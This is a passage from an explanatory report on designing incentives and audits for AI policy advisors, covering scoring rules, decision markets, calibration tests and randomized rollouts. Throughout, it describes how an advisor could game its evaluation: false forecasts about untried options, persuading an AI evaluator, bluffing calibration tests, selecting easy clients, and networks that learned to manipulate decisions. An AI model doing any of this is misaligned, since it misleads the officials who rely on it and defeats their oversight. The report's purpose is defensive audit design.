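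Giving the AI a structured workflow also helps. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Netflix built for its own analysts. A person writes the plan, an AI agent runs tested programs instead of writing its own, and a second AI criticizes the result. In one case, Netflix wanted to know whether a new type of entertainment kept customers subscribed. A language model working without the tool produced a polished report, but its estimate was four times as high as the tool's. Early users of the new entertainment were unlike other customers, and the tool's critic pointed out this lack of overlap.

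The Netflix team also tried the tool on LaLonde's job training data, disguised so that the model couldn't reproduce the well-known result. Its typical error was 19% of the true effect when the comparison group came from the Population Survey and 52% when it came from the Panel Study. The second error is large, but the tool's critic did not certify the Panel Study estimate in 19 of 20 attempts because so few people in that survey resembled the trainees. Netflix was testing its own tool, so an outside test would be more convincing.

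After an agent has run every analysis, somebody still has to decide what the results mean together. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) warns that this question becomes more important, and that a lot of nuance could be lost in answering it. Suppose 6 of the school district's 20 analyses find a significant gain in attendance. The district can't judge the advice by counting significant results, because even 20 out of 20 would be wrong if the adopters were already improving faster than all five comparison groups.

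An advisor could also influence the list of analyses. If it persuaded the auditor to add 20 slight variations on the six favorable ones, the share that found a gain would rise from 30% to 65% with no new evidence. Someone other than the advisor should therefore settle the list before seeing any results and leave out analyses that nobody would defend.

Because each analysis takes little work, the auditor can also judge the whole list at once by running all 20 analyses as a placebo test on each of 100 districts without the plan. This takes 2,000 analyses, about twice as many as Claude Code produced in the immigration study. If 15 of the 100 districts show six or more significant gains, six is not unusual, and the real adopter's result is weak evidence that the plan worked. The auditor can also test the AI analyst by letting it study those districts freely, without telling it that none of them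 had the plan. If it reports a significant gain in 30 of them, the auditor should give little weight to its finding that the plan worked in the 101st district, which did have it.

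## Rewarding the advisor for results

Most checks for selection bias, altered records and specification search happen after officials have followed the advice. A government could also try to encourage honesty from the start by asking the advisor to forecast each policy's result and rewarding accuracy. Most research on such rewards is mathematical and assumes idealized experts who maximize their expected reward. Only a few recent experiments have used neural networks or language models.

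### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. Suppose an advisor gives the probability p that a plan will meet a city's attendance target, and let Y be 1 if the plan meets it and 0 if not. One version of the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is

score = 1 − (p − Y)²

If the true chance of success is q, the expected score is

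1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

A weather forecaster can influence only the last term, which deducts nothing when p = q, so an honest forecast earns the most on average. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call a rule proper if no forecast earns more on average than an honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. Paying every forecaster $5 is proper, but it gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

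The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. An advisor whose forecasts decide which policy a city adopts can influence that term too, by steering the city toward a policy with a predictable result.

### When the forecast decides the policy

Suppose Policy A would succeed with probability 0.6 and Policy B with probability 0.1. The advisor knows this, and the city adopts whichever policy has the higher forecast. If the advisor is honest, the city adopts A and the expected score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the advisor reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the city adopts B and the expected score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91.

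The lie cuts the city's chance of success from 60% to 10%. But the city can check only the forecast for B, which was accurate, and nobody tests the false forecast for A. A ministry that ranked advisors by their average score would put the dishonest one first, and training an advisor on that score would push it toward the same lie.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that other scoring rules have the same problem. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they found that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric rule (one that doesn't specify which outcomes are good) can ensure that a single expert's forecasts lead to the best option. Chen and colleagues add that no rule of any kind can strictly reward honesty about every option if some options have no chance of being tried, because an expert loses nothing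 by being wrong about those.

Decision markets don't solve the problem either. In these markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks one, and forecasts about the others earn nothing. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but the last trader knows that solar's real chance is only 1/3. If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company builds wind and the correction earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar, and the trader can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for improving the solar forecast. The company ends up with the worse investment because the solar forecast was the one the trader could improve.

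### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues' repair is for the decision maker to choose every option with some positive probability and divide the score by that probability. If R(a) is the probability of choosing option a, and S(a) is the ordinary score for the forecast about it, the advisor's expected reward is

Σₐ R(a) × E[S(a)] ÷ R(a) = Σₐ E[S(a)]

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor's average reward is the same as if the city had tried every option and scored every forecast. The reward no longer depends on which option the city is likely to choose. The table shows this for Policies A and B.

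| How the city chooses and scores | Honest forecasts | Reporting 0.05 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better forecast | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Takes the better forecast 90% of the time, ordinary score | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Takes the better forecast 90% of the time, score divided by probability | 1.67 | 1.37 |

The middle row shows that randomizing is not enough without the division. The city now tests the false forecast for A one time in ten, but that is too rare to outweigh what the advisor gains by steering the city toward B.

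Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and those less likely to be graded count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

This repair is a form of randomization, because a city that draws its policy at random with known probabilities creates the comparison that auditors lack when they turn to quasi-experiments. Dividing by the probability is the same weighting that auditors use to estimate the results of a new bail rule from old decisions. If many cities did this, a ministry could estimate each policy's effect from the outcomes without trusting any forecast. The forecasts would still be useful, because they would let most cities adopt the policy that was likely to work.

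The city can make the probability of choosing its preferred policy as close to 1 as it likes, but giving the alternative only a tiny chance makes the reward erratic. If the city gives B a 1% chance each time, a single score can reach 100, and there is a 37% chance that the city would never choose B in 100 decisions. Hudson also points out that people often can't commit to trying an option they believe is very bad, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

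### Giving the advisor a share in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked what a decision maker can learn from one expert without randomizing. They proved that a reward that gives the expert no reason to offer bad advice can strictly encourage honesty only about which option is best and how much value to expect from it. It can't also reward the expert for predicting how variable the results will be or how likely a particular outcome is, because that would favor options with predictable results. For example, suppose the best plan could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability. Under the version of the quadratic rule they use, an honest forecast for that plan would earn 0.1 on average, while an honest forecast for a plan that was certain to fail would earn 1.

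The rewards that do work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. A simple version for a policy that either succeeds or fails is

reward = mY − m²/2

where m is the chance of success that the advisor reports. In effect, the advisor buys m shares that each pay 1 point if the policy succeeds. The price of each additional fraction of a share rises steadily from zero, so m shares cost m²/2 in total. The advisor does best to keep buying until the price reaches the true chance of success, q, which makes the expected reward q²/2. That is 0.18 for Policy A and 0.005 for Policy B, so an advisor that talked the city into B would lose almost everything.

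Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, none of them should be able to sell shares short, which means betting that the project will do badly. An expert who could make that bet would profit from giving bad advice.

Shares can make the recommendation honest, but they don't measure what the advice achieved. The city learns that A has a 60% chance of success but gets no reliable forecast for B, so it can't calculate the 50-point difference that an auditor would want to know. Shares also bring back selection bias if the advisor can choose its clients. The advisor would earn 0.405 points from a city that had a 90% chance of success with or without advice, more than twice what it gets for steering the first city to A.

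The adopter must also put a value on every possible outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in general. Because shares pay according to the recorded result, an advisor that can influence the record has a reason to do so.

### Advisors with other interests

Scoring rules usually assume that the expert cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, drops that assumption. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely, and asks a forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's compensation rule accounts for what the forecaster gains or loses from each decision, so that the total reward again works like a proper score.

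The same idea can be combined with shares. Suppose the advisor's developer sells software that only Policy B needs, and would earn a profit worth 0.2 points if B were adopted. Recommending B is now worth 0.205, more than the 0.18 for A. If the city pays 0.2 points whenever it adopts A, the advisor is better off recommending A. But to set that payment, the city has to know roughly how much the developer would gain. When the decision maker is unsure of the expert's interests, Boutilier can only limit how much the expert gains by lying and how much the decision maker loses.

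Another solution is to raise the stakes. If the city doubles the shares, A is worth 0.36 and B is worth 0.21, including the software profit. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a theoretical paper on paid advice from language models, shows that this works against outside interests but not when the advisor can sway the evaluator. Honest advice is guaranteed to pay best if

γ > D + 2Lε

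Here γ is the extra reward for honesty, and D is the advisor's outside interest in the decision. L is how much the reward can vary with the evaluator's verdict, and ε is how far the advisor's report can shift the probability of a given verdict. Larger rewards increase γ and L together, so they can outweigh D but can't offset ε. In the example, γ is 0.175 and L is at most 1. The guarantee fails once the report can shift the probability of a verdict by about 9 percentage points, however much the city increases the shares.

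A long, persuasive report could have that much influence if a language model reads it before judging whether the policy succeeded. Della Penna advises letting the report inform the decision but keeping it out of the evidence used to set its author's reward.

### Scoring two advisors against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more advisors for forecasts and pay each one for being more accurate than the others. With two advisors, the first one's reward is

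(first advisor's score) − (second advisor's score)

An easily predictable policy raises both scores equally, so neither advisor gains by steering the city toward it. In one version, the city judges each policy by the more favorable of the two forecasts. If both advisors are honest about A and B, the city adopts A and each earns zero. If only the first advisor reports 0.05 for A, the city still adopts A because the second reported 0.6, and the first loses 0.3025 points. If both report 0.05, the city adopts B and each earns zero, but the lie is unstable because either could earn 0.3025 by telling the truth about A. Hudson proved that among symmetric rules only this kind of zero-sum competition can work.

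The proof assumes that all the advisors have the same information. Suppose two advisors both know that policy A has a 0.6 chance of success, but only the first knows that policy B's chance is 0.4. The second believes it is 0.1. If the first advisor claims 0.61 for B, the city adopts B. The first advisor is off by 0.21 and the second by 0.3, so the first earns about 0.05 points for misleading the city into choosing a policy with a 0.4 chance of success instead of 0.6.

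Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions in an artificial environment. The networks could improve their scores by influencing which action the decision maker chose. With ordinary scores, they became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early in training. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results improved. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

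An advisor can also mislead by leaving something out. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) proved in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* that no reward can reliably lead a single advisor to list everything that matters to a decision and nothing else. It is possible with two advisors, where the first proposes a short list and the second wins points from the first if adding an item changes the decision.

They tried this with language models that chose tests to help a judge decide which of two computer programs was better. Claude Opus 5 proposed nearly 14 tests on average when simply asked for tests. When it was told to act as if it were competing under these rules, it proposed fewer tests and the judge decided correctly more often than with ordinary instructions. Training on the rewards shortened the lists for six of eight open models, mostly without making the decisions worse. Policy advice would be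 a harder case, because it can take years to find out which decision was right.

### Conditional forecasts

A forecast of many Covid-19 cases, or a warning that a pupil will drop out, may not come true once people act on it. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) recommend asking for a separate forecast for each possible action. A correct set of forecasts then exists, provided the forecasts affect the outcome only through the action. But the paper shows that ordinary scoring rules still don't reliably reward the correct set, and it proposes two replacements.

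One adds a small accuracy score to a reward for the result itself. If the city knows that the chances of success under any two policies differ by more than 0.4, it can pay

reward = Y + 0.4 × [1 − (p − Y)²]

An honest advisor then earns an average of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.904, and one that steers the city to B earns 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.464. The accuracy bonus has to be smaller than the difference between the policies. If they might differ by only 2 percentage points, the bonus has to be under 0.02, which would hardly reward accuracy.

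The other replacement removes the reward for choosing something predictable. When a policy has been tried n times and succeeded in a share s of them, the advisor's penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s) ÷ (n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in s, so on average the penalty depends only on how far the forecast was from the true probability. An honest advisor's expected penalty is zero whether the city adopts A or B. But if the city always adopts B, an advisor that lies about A and tells the truth about B also has an expected penalty of zero. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to lie about A but doesn't create one to tell the truth about it.

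### Paying for failure

Rewards for results can also make an advisor too cautious. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) presents a mathematical model of human advisors who worry about their reputations. A failed project damages an advisor's reputation, but nobody sees the good projects the advisor never proposes. In the model, the cheapest way to encourage worthwhile risks is to pay the advisor when a recommended project fails.

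Suppose an organization wants advisers to recommend any project with at least a 50% chance of success, and an adviser considering a project at exactly 50% needs another $10,000 in expected pay to recommend it. A $20,000 bonus would be enough, whether it was paid for success or for failure. But the adviser also recommends better projects, so the average recommendation might have a 75% chance of success. A success bonus would then cost an average of $15,000 per recommendation, mostly for projects the adviser would have recommended anyway, while a failure payment would cost only $5,000.

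The advisor must still be better off after a success than after a failure, or the payment would encourage bad projects. The model also assumes that the organization always carries out a recommended project. AI advisors have no careers to protect, but they could become similarly cautious if their developers retrain or replace them after each public failure and never count missed opportunities.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

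Before rewarding an advisor, a ministry may want to know whether the advisor has any expertise. A common test is calibration, which checks whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If 30% of projects succeed, an advisor can pass by giving every project a 30% chance, even if it can't tell a good project from a bad one.

An advisor doesn't even need to know the average. The economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that anyone can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Alvaro Sandroni extended this in 2003 to every finite test that uses only forecasts and outcomes. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) state the theorem in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*. If a fully informed expert is likely to pass such a test, a completely ignorant one can be just as likely to pass, whatever the outcomes.

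The proof treats the test as a game. Let V be the chance of passing, which depends on the process P that generates the outcomes and on the random mix of theories, ζ, from which the forecaster draws. Someone who knows P passes with probability at least 1 − ε. In a zero-sum game with randomized strategies, it makes no difference who commits first, so

max over ζ of (min over P of V) = min over P of (max over ζ of V) ≥ 1 − ε

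A forecaster who must choose ζ knowing nothing about P (the left side) gets the same guarantee as one who knows P before choosing (the right side).

The forecaster has to randomize because, for any fixed rule, some sequence of outcomes will contradict its forecasts. For instance, projects might succeed whenever the forecast is below 50% and fail whenever it is higher. Outcomes determined before a random forecast is drawn can't contradict it so consistently.

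Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, explain why this matters for contracts. Suppose a ministry pays an advisor $10,000 and charges a $50,000 penalty for failing a test that an informed advisor fails 5% of the time. An informed advisor expects to make $7,500. The penalty is meant to deter ignorant advisors, but an ignorant advisor that knows how to pass the test also expects about $7,500, so both accept.

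### Ways around the theorem

One solution is to restrict what the advisor can say. Suppose it must name a single success rate before 1,000 similar and independent cases, and passes if the observed rate is within 4 percentage points of that number. An advisor that names the true rate passes at least about 99% of the time. An advisor that guesses passes only about 8% of the time, averaged over all possible rates.

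The protection disappears if the advisor can give a mixture of rates, such as "probably 20%, but possibly 70%", and update its forecasts as results come in. Sandroni and Shmaya show that an ignorant advisor can then beat finite tests again, even if everyone agrees that the order of the cases carries no information. With that agreement and unlimited data, they could construct a test that no ignorant forecaster is sure to pass. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) finds a close connection between the conditions under which people learn from data to forecast accurately and those under which a test can expose a bluffer.

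Another approach is Olszewski and Sandroni's test, which requires the advisor to give a complete theory in advance, including what it would predict after events that never happen. An ignorant advisor will fail this test on some sequences of outcomes, no matter how it randomizes. But Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that those sequences are likely, and they don't confidently recommend using the test. Choosing an ordinary test at random doesn't help, because an advisor that knows the odds of each test being chosen can prepare for the whole set.

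Bluffing may also be hard in practice. The theorem shows that a successful strategy exists but not how to find it, and researchers have designed a test that takes a great deal of computation to beat.

By contrast, Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya argued in their 2008 paper *You won't harm me if you fool me* that a decision maker can choose a test so that an ignorant expert who passes it does little harm, compared with what the decision maker would have done alone. That offers some protection to a ministry whose own judgment is sound. But the ministry would still be paying for expertise it didn't get, and it could miss a better policy that a real expert would have found.

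### Which assumptions hold for an AI advisor

The theory assumes that an advisor tries to maximize its expected score. Training on scores makes a model more likely to do this, but how much more depends on the training data. A model that learns only from past cases can't raise its score by steering decisions, because officials have already made them. In Hudson's experiments, the networks learned to manipulate when training rewarded them for the effect of their forecasts on the decision.

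Training on old records doesn't fully protect against steering. Hudson warns that a model could start to steer once it detects that its forecasts affect real decisions, or that competition could favor models that happen to steer.

The division in Chen and colleagues' repair has to be exact, but a few very large scores can then dominate training. A developer might limit each score to 2 points to keep training stable. In the example where the city follows the better forecast 90% of the time, honesty would then average 0.96 points and the lie about A would average 1.05, so the advisor would again score higher by lying.

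Hudson's assumption of shared information suits AI systems better than people, because two copies of a model can receive exactly the same data. But if both copies wrongly believe that B is better than A, both can report honestly and the city will still adopt the wrong policy. Two copies from one developer may also share an interest in selling that developer's software, and rewarding each for being more accurate than the other doesn't remove that interest.

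Training or selecting models on a calibration test could produce an AI advisor that passes without knowing which projects will succeed, even if it never intends to bluff. But auditors can question an AI in ways that would be impractical with a person. They can freeze a copy and ask what it would forecast after many different sequences of results, including ones that never happened. Just 20 yes-or-no results can form about a million sequences, so the auditor would have to check a sample and keep the advisor from learning which ones.

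## Setting up the audit before the advice is followed

Scoring rules and lotteries between policies can reward an advisor for honest forecasts, but a city still has to measure what the advice achieved. Auditors can prevent many kinds of gaming by settling the details of the audit before anyone follows the advice. Suppose an AI system recommends new signal timings for 60 junctions in a hypothetical city, where vehicles wait an average of 30 seconds at each junction.

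### Recording the advice

Before engineers change anything, the city files a dated copy of the new timings for all 60 junctions and notes the version of the AI model. It also files the options the advisor rejected and two forecasts of average delay, 26 seconds with the new timings and 31 seconds without them. With both forecasts on file, nobody can later claim that the predicted improvement was smaller, or that traffic would have become much worse without the new timings.

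The advisor can still exaggerate the do-nothing forecast. If it forecasts 35 seconds instead of 31, and delay stays at 30, the timings will seem to have saved 5 seconds. The auditor should use the forecasts only to judge the advisor's accuracy, and should measure the effect against junctions whose timings haven't changed.

The rejected options show what the city might have done instead. An auditor could test one of them, such as an ordinary retiming by the city's engineers, at the comparison junctions. But if the ordinary retiming saves 3 seconds and the advisor's timings save 4, detecting the 1-second difference takes about 16 times as many junctions as detecting the full 4-second saving.

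Filing all 60 plans before anyone knows which junctions will change first also stops the advisor from saving its best work for those junctions. But the plans then have to stay fixed, so a plan written in February may suit September's traffic badly.

### Taking choices away from the advisor

The advisor chose the 60 junctions, perhaps because it knew nearby roadworks were about to end. If the city draws lots to decide which junctions change first, this knowledge gives the advisor no advantage, because delays will also fall at the junctions still waiting. The result applies only to the kind of junction the advisor picked, so officials should test the system at a random sample of the others before extending it.

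The transport department sets the start dates from the school calendar, so the advisor can't start just after a bad month or argue later for a different baseline. If the system scores junctions, an official sets the cutoff after the scores are final. These rules may delay help for a junction that obviously needs it.

The department also chooses which outcome to measure. If it counted only vehicle delays, the advisor could appear to succeed by making pedestrians wait longer. When 1,000 drivers an hour each save 4 seconds and 500 pedestrians each wait 8 seconds longer, the total waiting time is unchanged. The city therefore measures the average delay for everyone who uses a junction. It uses its own cameras, which cost money, instead of the advisor's phone data. Officials may have their own reasons to prefer a flattering measure, so an outside auditor should approve the choice.

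### Random order

Retiming one junction can push its queue to the next, so the city divides the 60 junctions into 20 groups of three neighbors. It draws lots to decide which ten groups switch in March and which ten switch in September, so neither the advisor nor an official can choose which go first. For the six months in between, the auditor can compare the change in delay in the early groups with the change in the late ones.

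The UK government's evaluation guide, the *Magenta Book* (2026), recommends phased starts if the first group's results will appear before the second group begins. Traffic signal timings meet that condition because they affect delay within days, but a plan to raise graduation rates would not.

Governments can run lotteries as part of ordinary administration. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) describes a program for unemployed people that drew about 150 new claimants a week by lottery, later 135, from February 2022 to September 2023. For non-veterans, the computer based each draw on the claimant's social security number and the time in microseconds, which would be hard for an official to manipulate. The evaluators also checked whether the two groups in each week's draw had similar characteristics.

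The size of the effect that the city's audit can detect depends on the number of groups:

smallest detectable saving ≈ 3 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of early and late groups, and s is the standard deviation of the change in delay across groups. Multiplying by 3 gives the audit about an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of that size. If s is 3 seconds, the smallest detectable saving is about 4 seconds, or 13% of the average delay. That is roughly the improvement Boston reported, so the audit could easily miss a smaller but still worthwhile saving. If two years of earlier records helped the auditor reduce s to 2 seconds, the smallest detectable saving would be 2.7 seconds.

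### Likely spillovers

Even when junctions are grouped, queues may spread to junctions still waiting for the new timings, and drivers may switch to the faster roads. If the new timings save 4 seconds where they are in use and add 1 second at the rest of the 60 junctions, the auditor will measure a saving of 5 seconds, but the average saving across all 60 will be only 1.5 seconds. The auditor should therefore also measure delay at junctions between the groups and just outside them.

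Larger groups would contain more of the spillovers but make the audit less precise. With ten groups of six junctions and the same variation between groups, the smallest detectable saving would rise to about 6 seconds.

Some places may be only partly treated. *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (2026) discusses this problem in a rollout of payment cards in India. Researchers who counted "buffer" areas there as 10–50% treated, instead of untreated, typically estimated larger total effects. The paper's method also involves rerunning the program's lottery with the original computer scripts to see what chance alone could produce.

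The city can do the same if it keeps its own script. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 groups out of 20. If fewer than 5% of a large sample of those choices give an apparent saving as big as the real draw did, luck is unlikely to explain the result.

### The ethical objection

Critics object that lotteries withhold something useful from people by chance. If the new timings save 4 seconds per vehicle and 20,000 vehicles a day use each junction, delaying the timings at 30 junctions for 180 days loses drivers 120,000 hours.

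The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* says this objection is easy to overcome if nobody knows whether the policy works, or if demand exceeds supply. Both could be true here. The new timings might increase delay, in which case the lottery protects half the junctions for six months. Engineers may also need until September to retime all 60 junctions, so some would have to wait anyway. This argument is weaker when officials already have good evidence that the advice helps, or when waiting could cause serious harm.

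### Advice that officials use every day

Signal timings work without further decisions, but a judge or doctor may use an advisor hundreds of times and gradually trust it more or less. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with such changes. They divide the effect into two parts:

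effect after repeated use = effect at first use + change caused by repeated use

If advice prevents 5 errors per 100 decisions at first, but officials later stop questioning it and make 2 more errors, the lasting benefit is 3 fewer errors per 100 decisions. Hiding the advice in randomly chosen cases, as the Dane County trial did, can give a biased estimate of this benefit because what officials learn in one case may affect the next.

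Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some officials the advice throughout, giving others none, and assigning the rest random start or stop dates. Officials who lose the advice show whether using it has made them better or worse at deciding alone. However, fewer officials contribute to the main comparison at any time. The design is for algorithms that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial, which excludes many language models.

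### Random encouragement

Sometimes a city can't tell its engineers which timings to use, but it can randomly choose which of them get help installing the new ones. Suppose this help raises the share of groups that adopt the timings from 40% to 80% and lowers average delay by 1.6 seconds. Dividing the drop in delay by the rise in adoption, as in a fuzzy cutoff design, gives an estimate that the timings reduce delay by 1.6 ÷ 0.4 = 4 seconds.

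Random encouragement prevents an advisor from getting credit for persuading only the engineers whose junctions were about to improve. But it makes the audit much less precise. With 20 groups, the smallest detectable saving from the timings would be 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 seconds, a third of all delay. Detecting a 4-second saving would take about 125 groups. The estimate is also wrong if the help reduces delay other than through the timings, for example because the visiting engineer repairs a broken vehicle detector.

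### A lottery near the cutoff

A city that can retime only ten groups may want to start with those that the advisor expects to benefit most. In a tie-breaker design, the highest-ranked groups always get the new timings, the lowest-ranked never do, and the city draws lots to decide which of the groups in between get them. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) reports that researchers in Nebraska evaluated student aid this way.

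If Δ is the share of cases in the lottery, Owen and Varian show that

precision compared with a strict cutoff = 1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

A value of 2 means a strict cutoff would need twice as many cases for an equally precise estimate. The formula assumes that half the cases get the treatment, that ranks are evenly spaced, and that outcomes follow a straight line with and without the treatment.

The lottery reduces the total time saved because it replaces some groups that would benefit more with groups that would benefit less. Suppose the time saved rises steadily from 2 seconds in the lowest-ranked groups to 6 seconds in the highest-ranked.

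| Groups in the lottery | Precision compared with a strict cutoff | Average saving where timings change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5.00 seconds |
| Middle 4 | 1.2 | 4.96 seconds |
| Middle 10 | 2.3 | 4.75 seconds |
| All 20 | 4.0 | 4.00 seconds |

Drawing lots among the middle ten more than doubles the precision and reduces the average saving by only a quarter of a second. It also stops the advisor from gaining by moving a group just across a cutoff. If the scores follow a bell curve, randomizing everyone multiplies the precision by 2.75 instead of 4. Kluger and Owen (2021) found in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* that these designs keep their advantage without the straight-line assumption when the aim is to estimate an average effect or effects at several scores. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) shows that when fewer than half the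 cases can get the treatment, other ways of distributing the randomization do better than a simple middle band.

An advisor could still influence this comparison through the groups outside the lottery, for example by giving top ranks to junctions it knows will improve. An auditor who distrusts the ranking can compare only the ten groups in the lottery. That comparison doesn't depend on a straight line, but with five groups on each side, the smallest detectable saving is again about 6 seconds.

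A tie-breaker design, like a strict cutoff, does not measure the effects of the ranking itself. Measuring those effects would require randomizing which cities use the ranking. Imai and colleagues mention a similar trial in Canada that randomized which first-year university students could win a scholarship by reaching a set grade.

### Fixing the analysis and checking it

The auditor writes the analysis plan before the first groups switch, so nobody can try several outcomes or periods and report the best one. The plan should also cover likely problems, and Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink recommend "what if" rules in *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*. For example, the auditor could commit to using bus location data if more than five cameras fail. If the auditor has to depart from the plan, they should explain why and also report a result that follows the original plan as closely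 as possible.

Preregistration takes staff time, and a plan may no longer fit if the policy changes. Publishing the plan also lets the advisor see what the auditor will measure. The first set of timings is already on file, but the advisor could tune later updates to the hours and junctions in the plan.

Blumenau and colleagues describe sending a time-stamped copy of the plan to the UK government's Evaluation Task Force when publishing it would be inappropriate. A city could similarly deposit its plan with an independent body and publish it with the results. Until then, the public would have to trust that body.

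For a placebo test, the auditor can use delay between midnight and 5 a.m., when the old timings still apply. If night delay also falls in the early groups, engineers may have repaired detectors there while installing the new timings, or someone may have altered the records. Placebo tests need extra data, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm, so the plan should name only one or two.

The auditor then gives the data to two independent teams, with the early and late groups labeled only A and B. This makes it harder for either team to favor the advisor. AI analysts could do some of the work if they come from a developer with no stake in the result. The city has to pay for both teams and protect any data about individual journeys. Because the teams may disagree, the plan also has to specify which calculation counts.

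### What would count as failure

Suppose officials decide in advance to keep the system only if it saves at least 3 seconds. With ten early and ten late groups, the margin of error is about 2.8 seconds either way.

| Estimated saving | What the 95% interval excludes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.2 seconds | A saving of 3 seconds or more | Failure |
| 0.2 to 2.8 seconds | Neither no saving nor a saving of 3 seconds | Undecided |
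| More than 2.8 seconds | No saving | Success |

A verdict of success means only that the timings saved some time. The estimate would have to be above 5.8 seconds to show that they saved at least 3, and the advisor forecast only 5. An estimate below 2.2 seconds would contradict that forecast, even if the verdict was undecided.

The audit is better at detecting a large saving than at proving failure. If the timings do nothing, there is about a 55% chance that the audit will show failure, and most other results will be undecided. The advisor could call an undecided result promising, so the city also has to decide beforehand how it will respond to one. It could postpone the September switch to collect more data, or end the contract unless the result is a clear success.

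Six months is too short to judge effects on rare events such as serious crashes. The city therefore needs separate safety rules, such as a minimum pedestrian crossing time that no plan may shorten.

### Official standards

The UK government's guidance on evaluating AI interventions, updated in July 2025, recommends that evaluators consider a randomized trial first. It notes that officials can often control who uses an AI system and when, so they can randomize access, timing or encouragement. Where they can't, it suggests using cutoffs or staggered starts. In one invented example, an AI system that warns doctors about patients with lung disease has already gone to 300 practices that volunteered, so it is too late for a trial and the evaluators have to use matched difference-in-differences.

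The Magenta Book revision of May 2026 was the most significant change to the government's evaluation standards since 2020, according to the UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). It added advice on preregistration and on adapting policies during testing. *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, a supplement updated the same month, ranks designs by how well they can show that a policy caused a result:

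| Rating | Designs |
|---|---|
| Strong | Random allocation; well-matched comparison groups; difference-in-differences with strong evidence of parallel past trends |
| Weaker or riskier | Unmatched comparison groups; predicted against actual results, including interrupted time series; before-and-after comparisons with no comparison group |

The supplement counts cutoff designs among the strong quasi-experiments but doesn't rank synthetic control. The Magenta Book itself groups interrupted time series with difference-in-differences and calls them a "strong design when randomisation is not possible." An evaluator with a single time series could therefore cite the Magenta Book to defend it, while a critic could cite the supplement.

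The Australian Treasury gives similar advice on planning. Its *Preregistration and pre-analysis plans* directs evaluators to free public registries and lets them amend a trial's registration after submitting it.

The UK standards' advice on choosing a design doesn't cover an advisor that adapts to the evaluation. The Magenta Book's section on AI is about evaluators using AI as a tool. The guidance on AI interventions comes closest. It warns that AI systems may pursue an objective in unintended ways and that self-learning systems may drift from their purpose, and it gives these as reasons to look for side effects and repeat the evaluation. But repeating the evaluation could also give an advisor more chances to learn what evaluators measure.

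In another invented example from the guidance, an AI system flags suspicious grant applications, and evaluators use successful appeals to estimate how many honest applicants officials wrongly reject. A system trained to keep successful appeals low could learn to flag honest people who rarely appeal. The guidance acknowledges that not everyone appeals and suggests having other people check the decisions directly, which would also expose this gaming. But it suggests the check as a way to measure errors more accurately, and notes that it could be time-consuming.

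The ranking also doesn't account for who chose the cases. A matched comparison counts as strong if the groups are alike on the relevant recorded factors, even if the advisor picked the sites using information missing from the records. When the advisor has a stake in the result, a lower-ranked before-and-after study with a start date fixed by law could be more trustworthy than that comparison.
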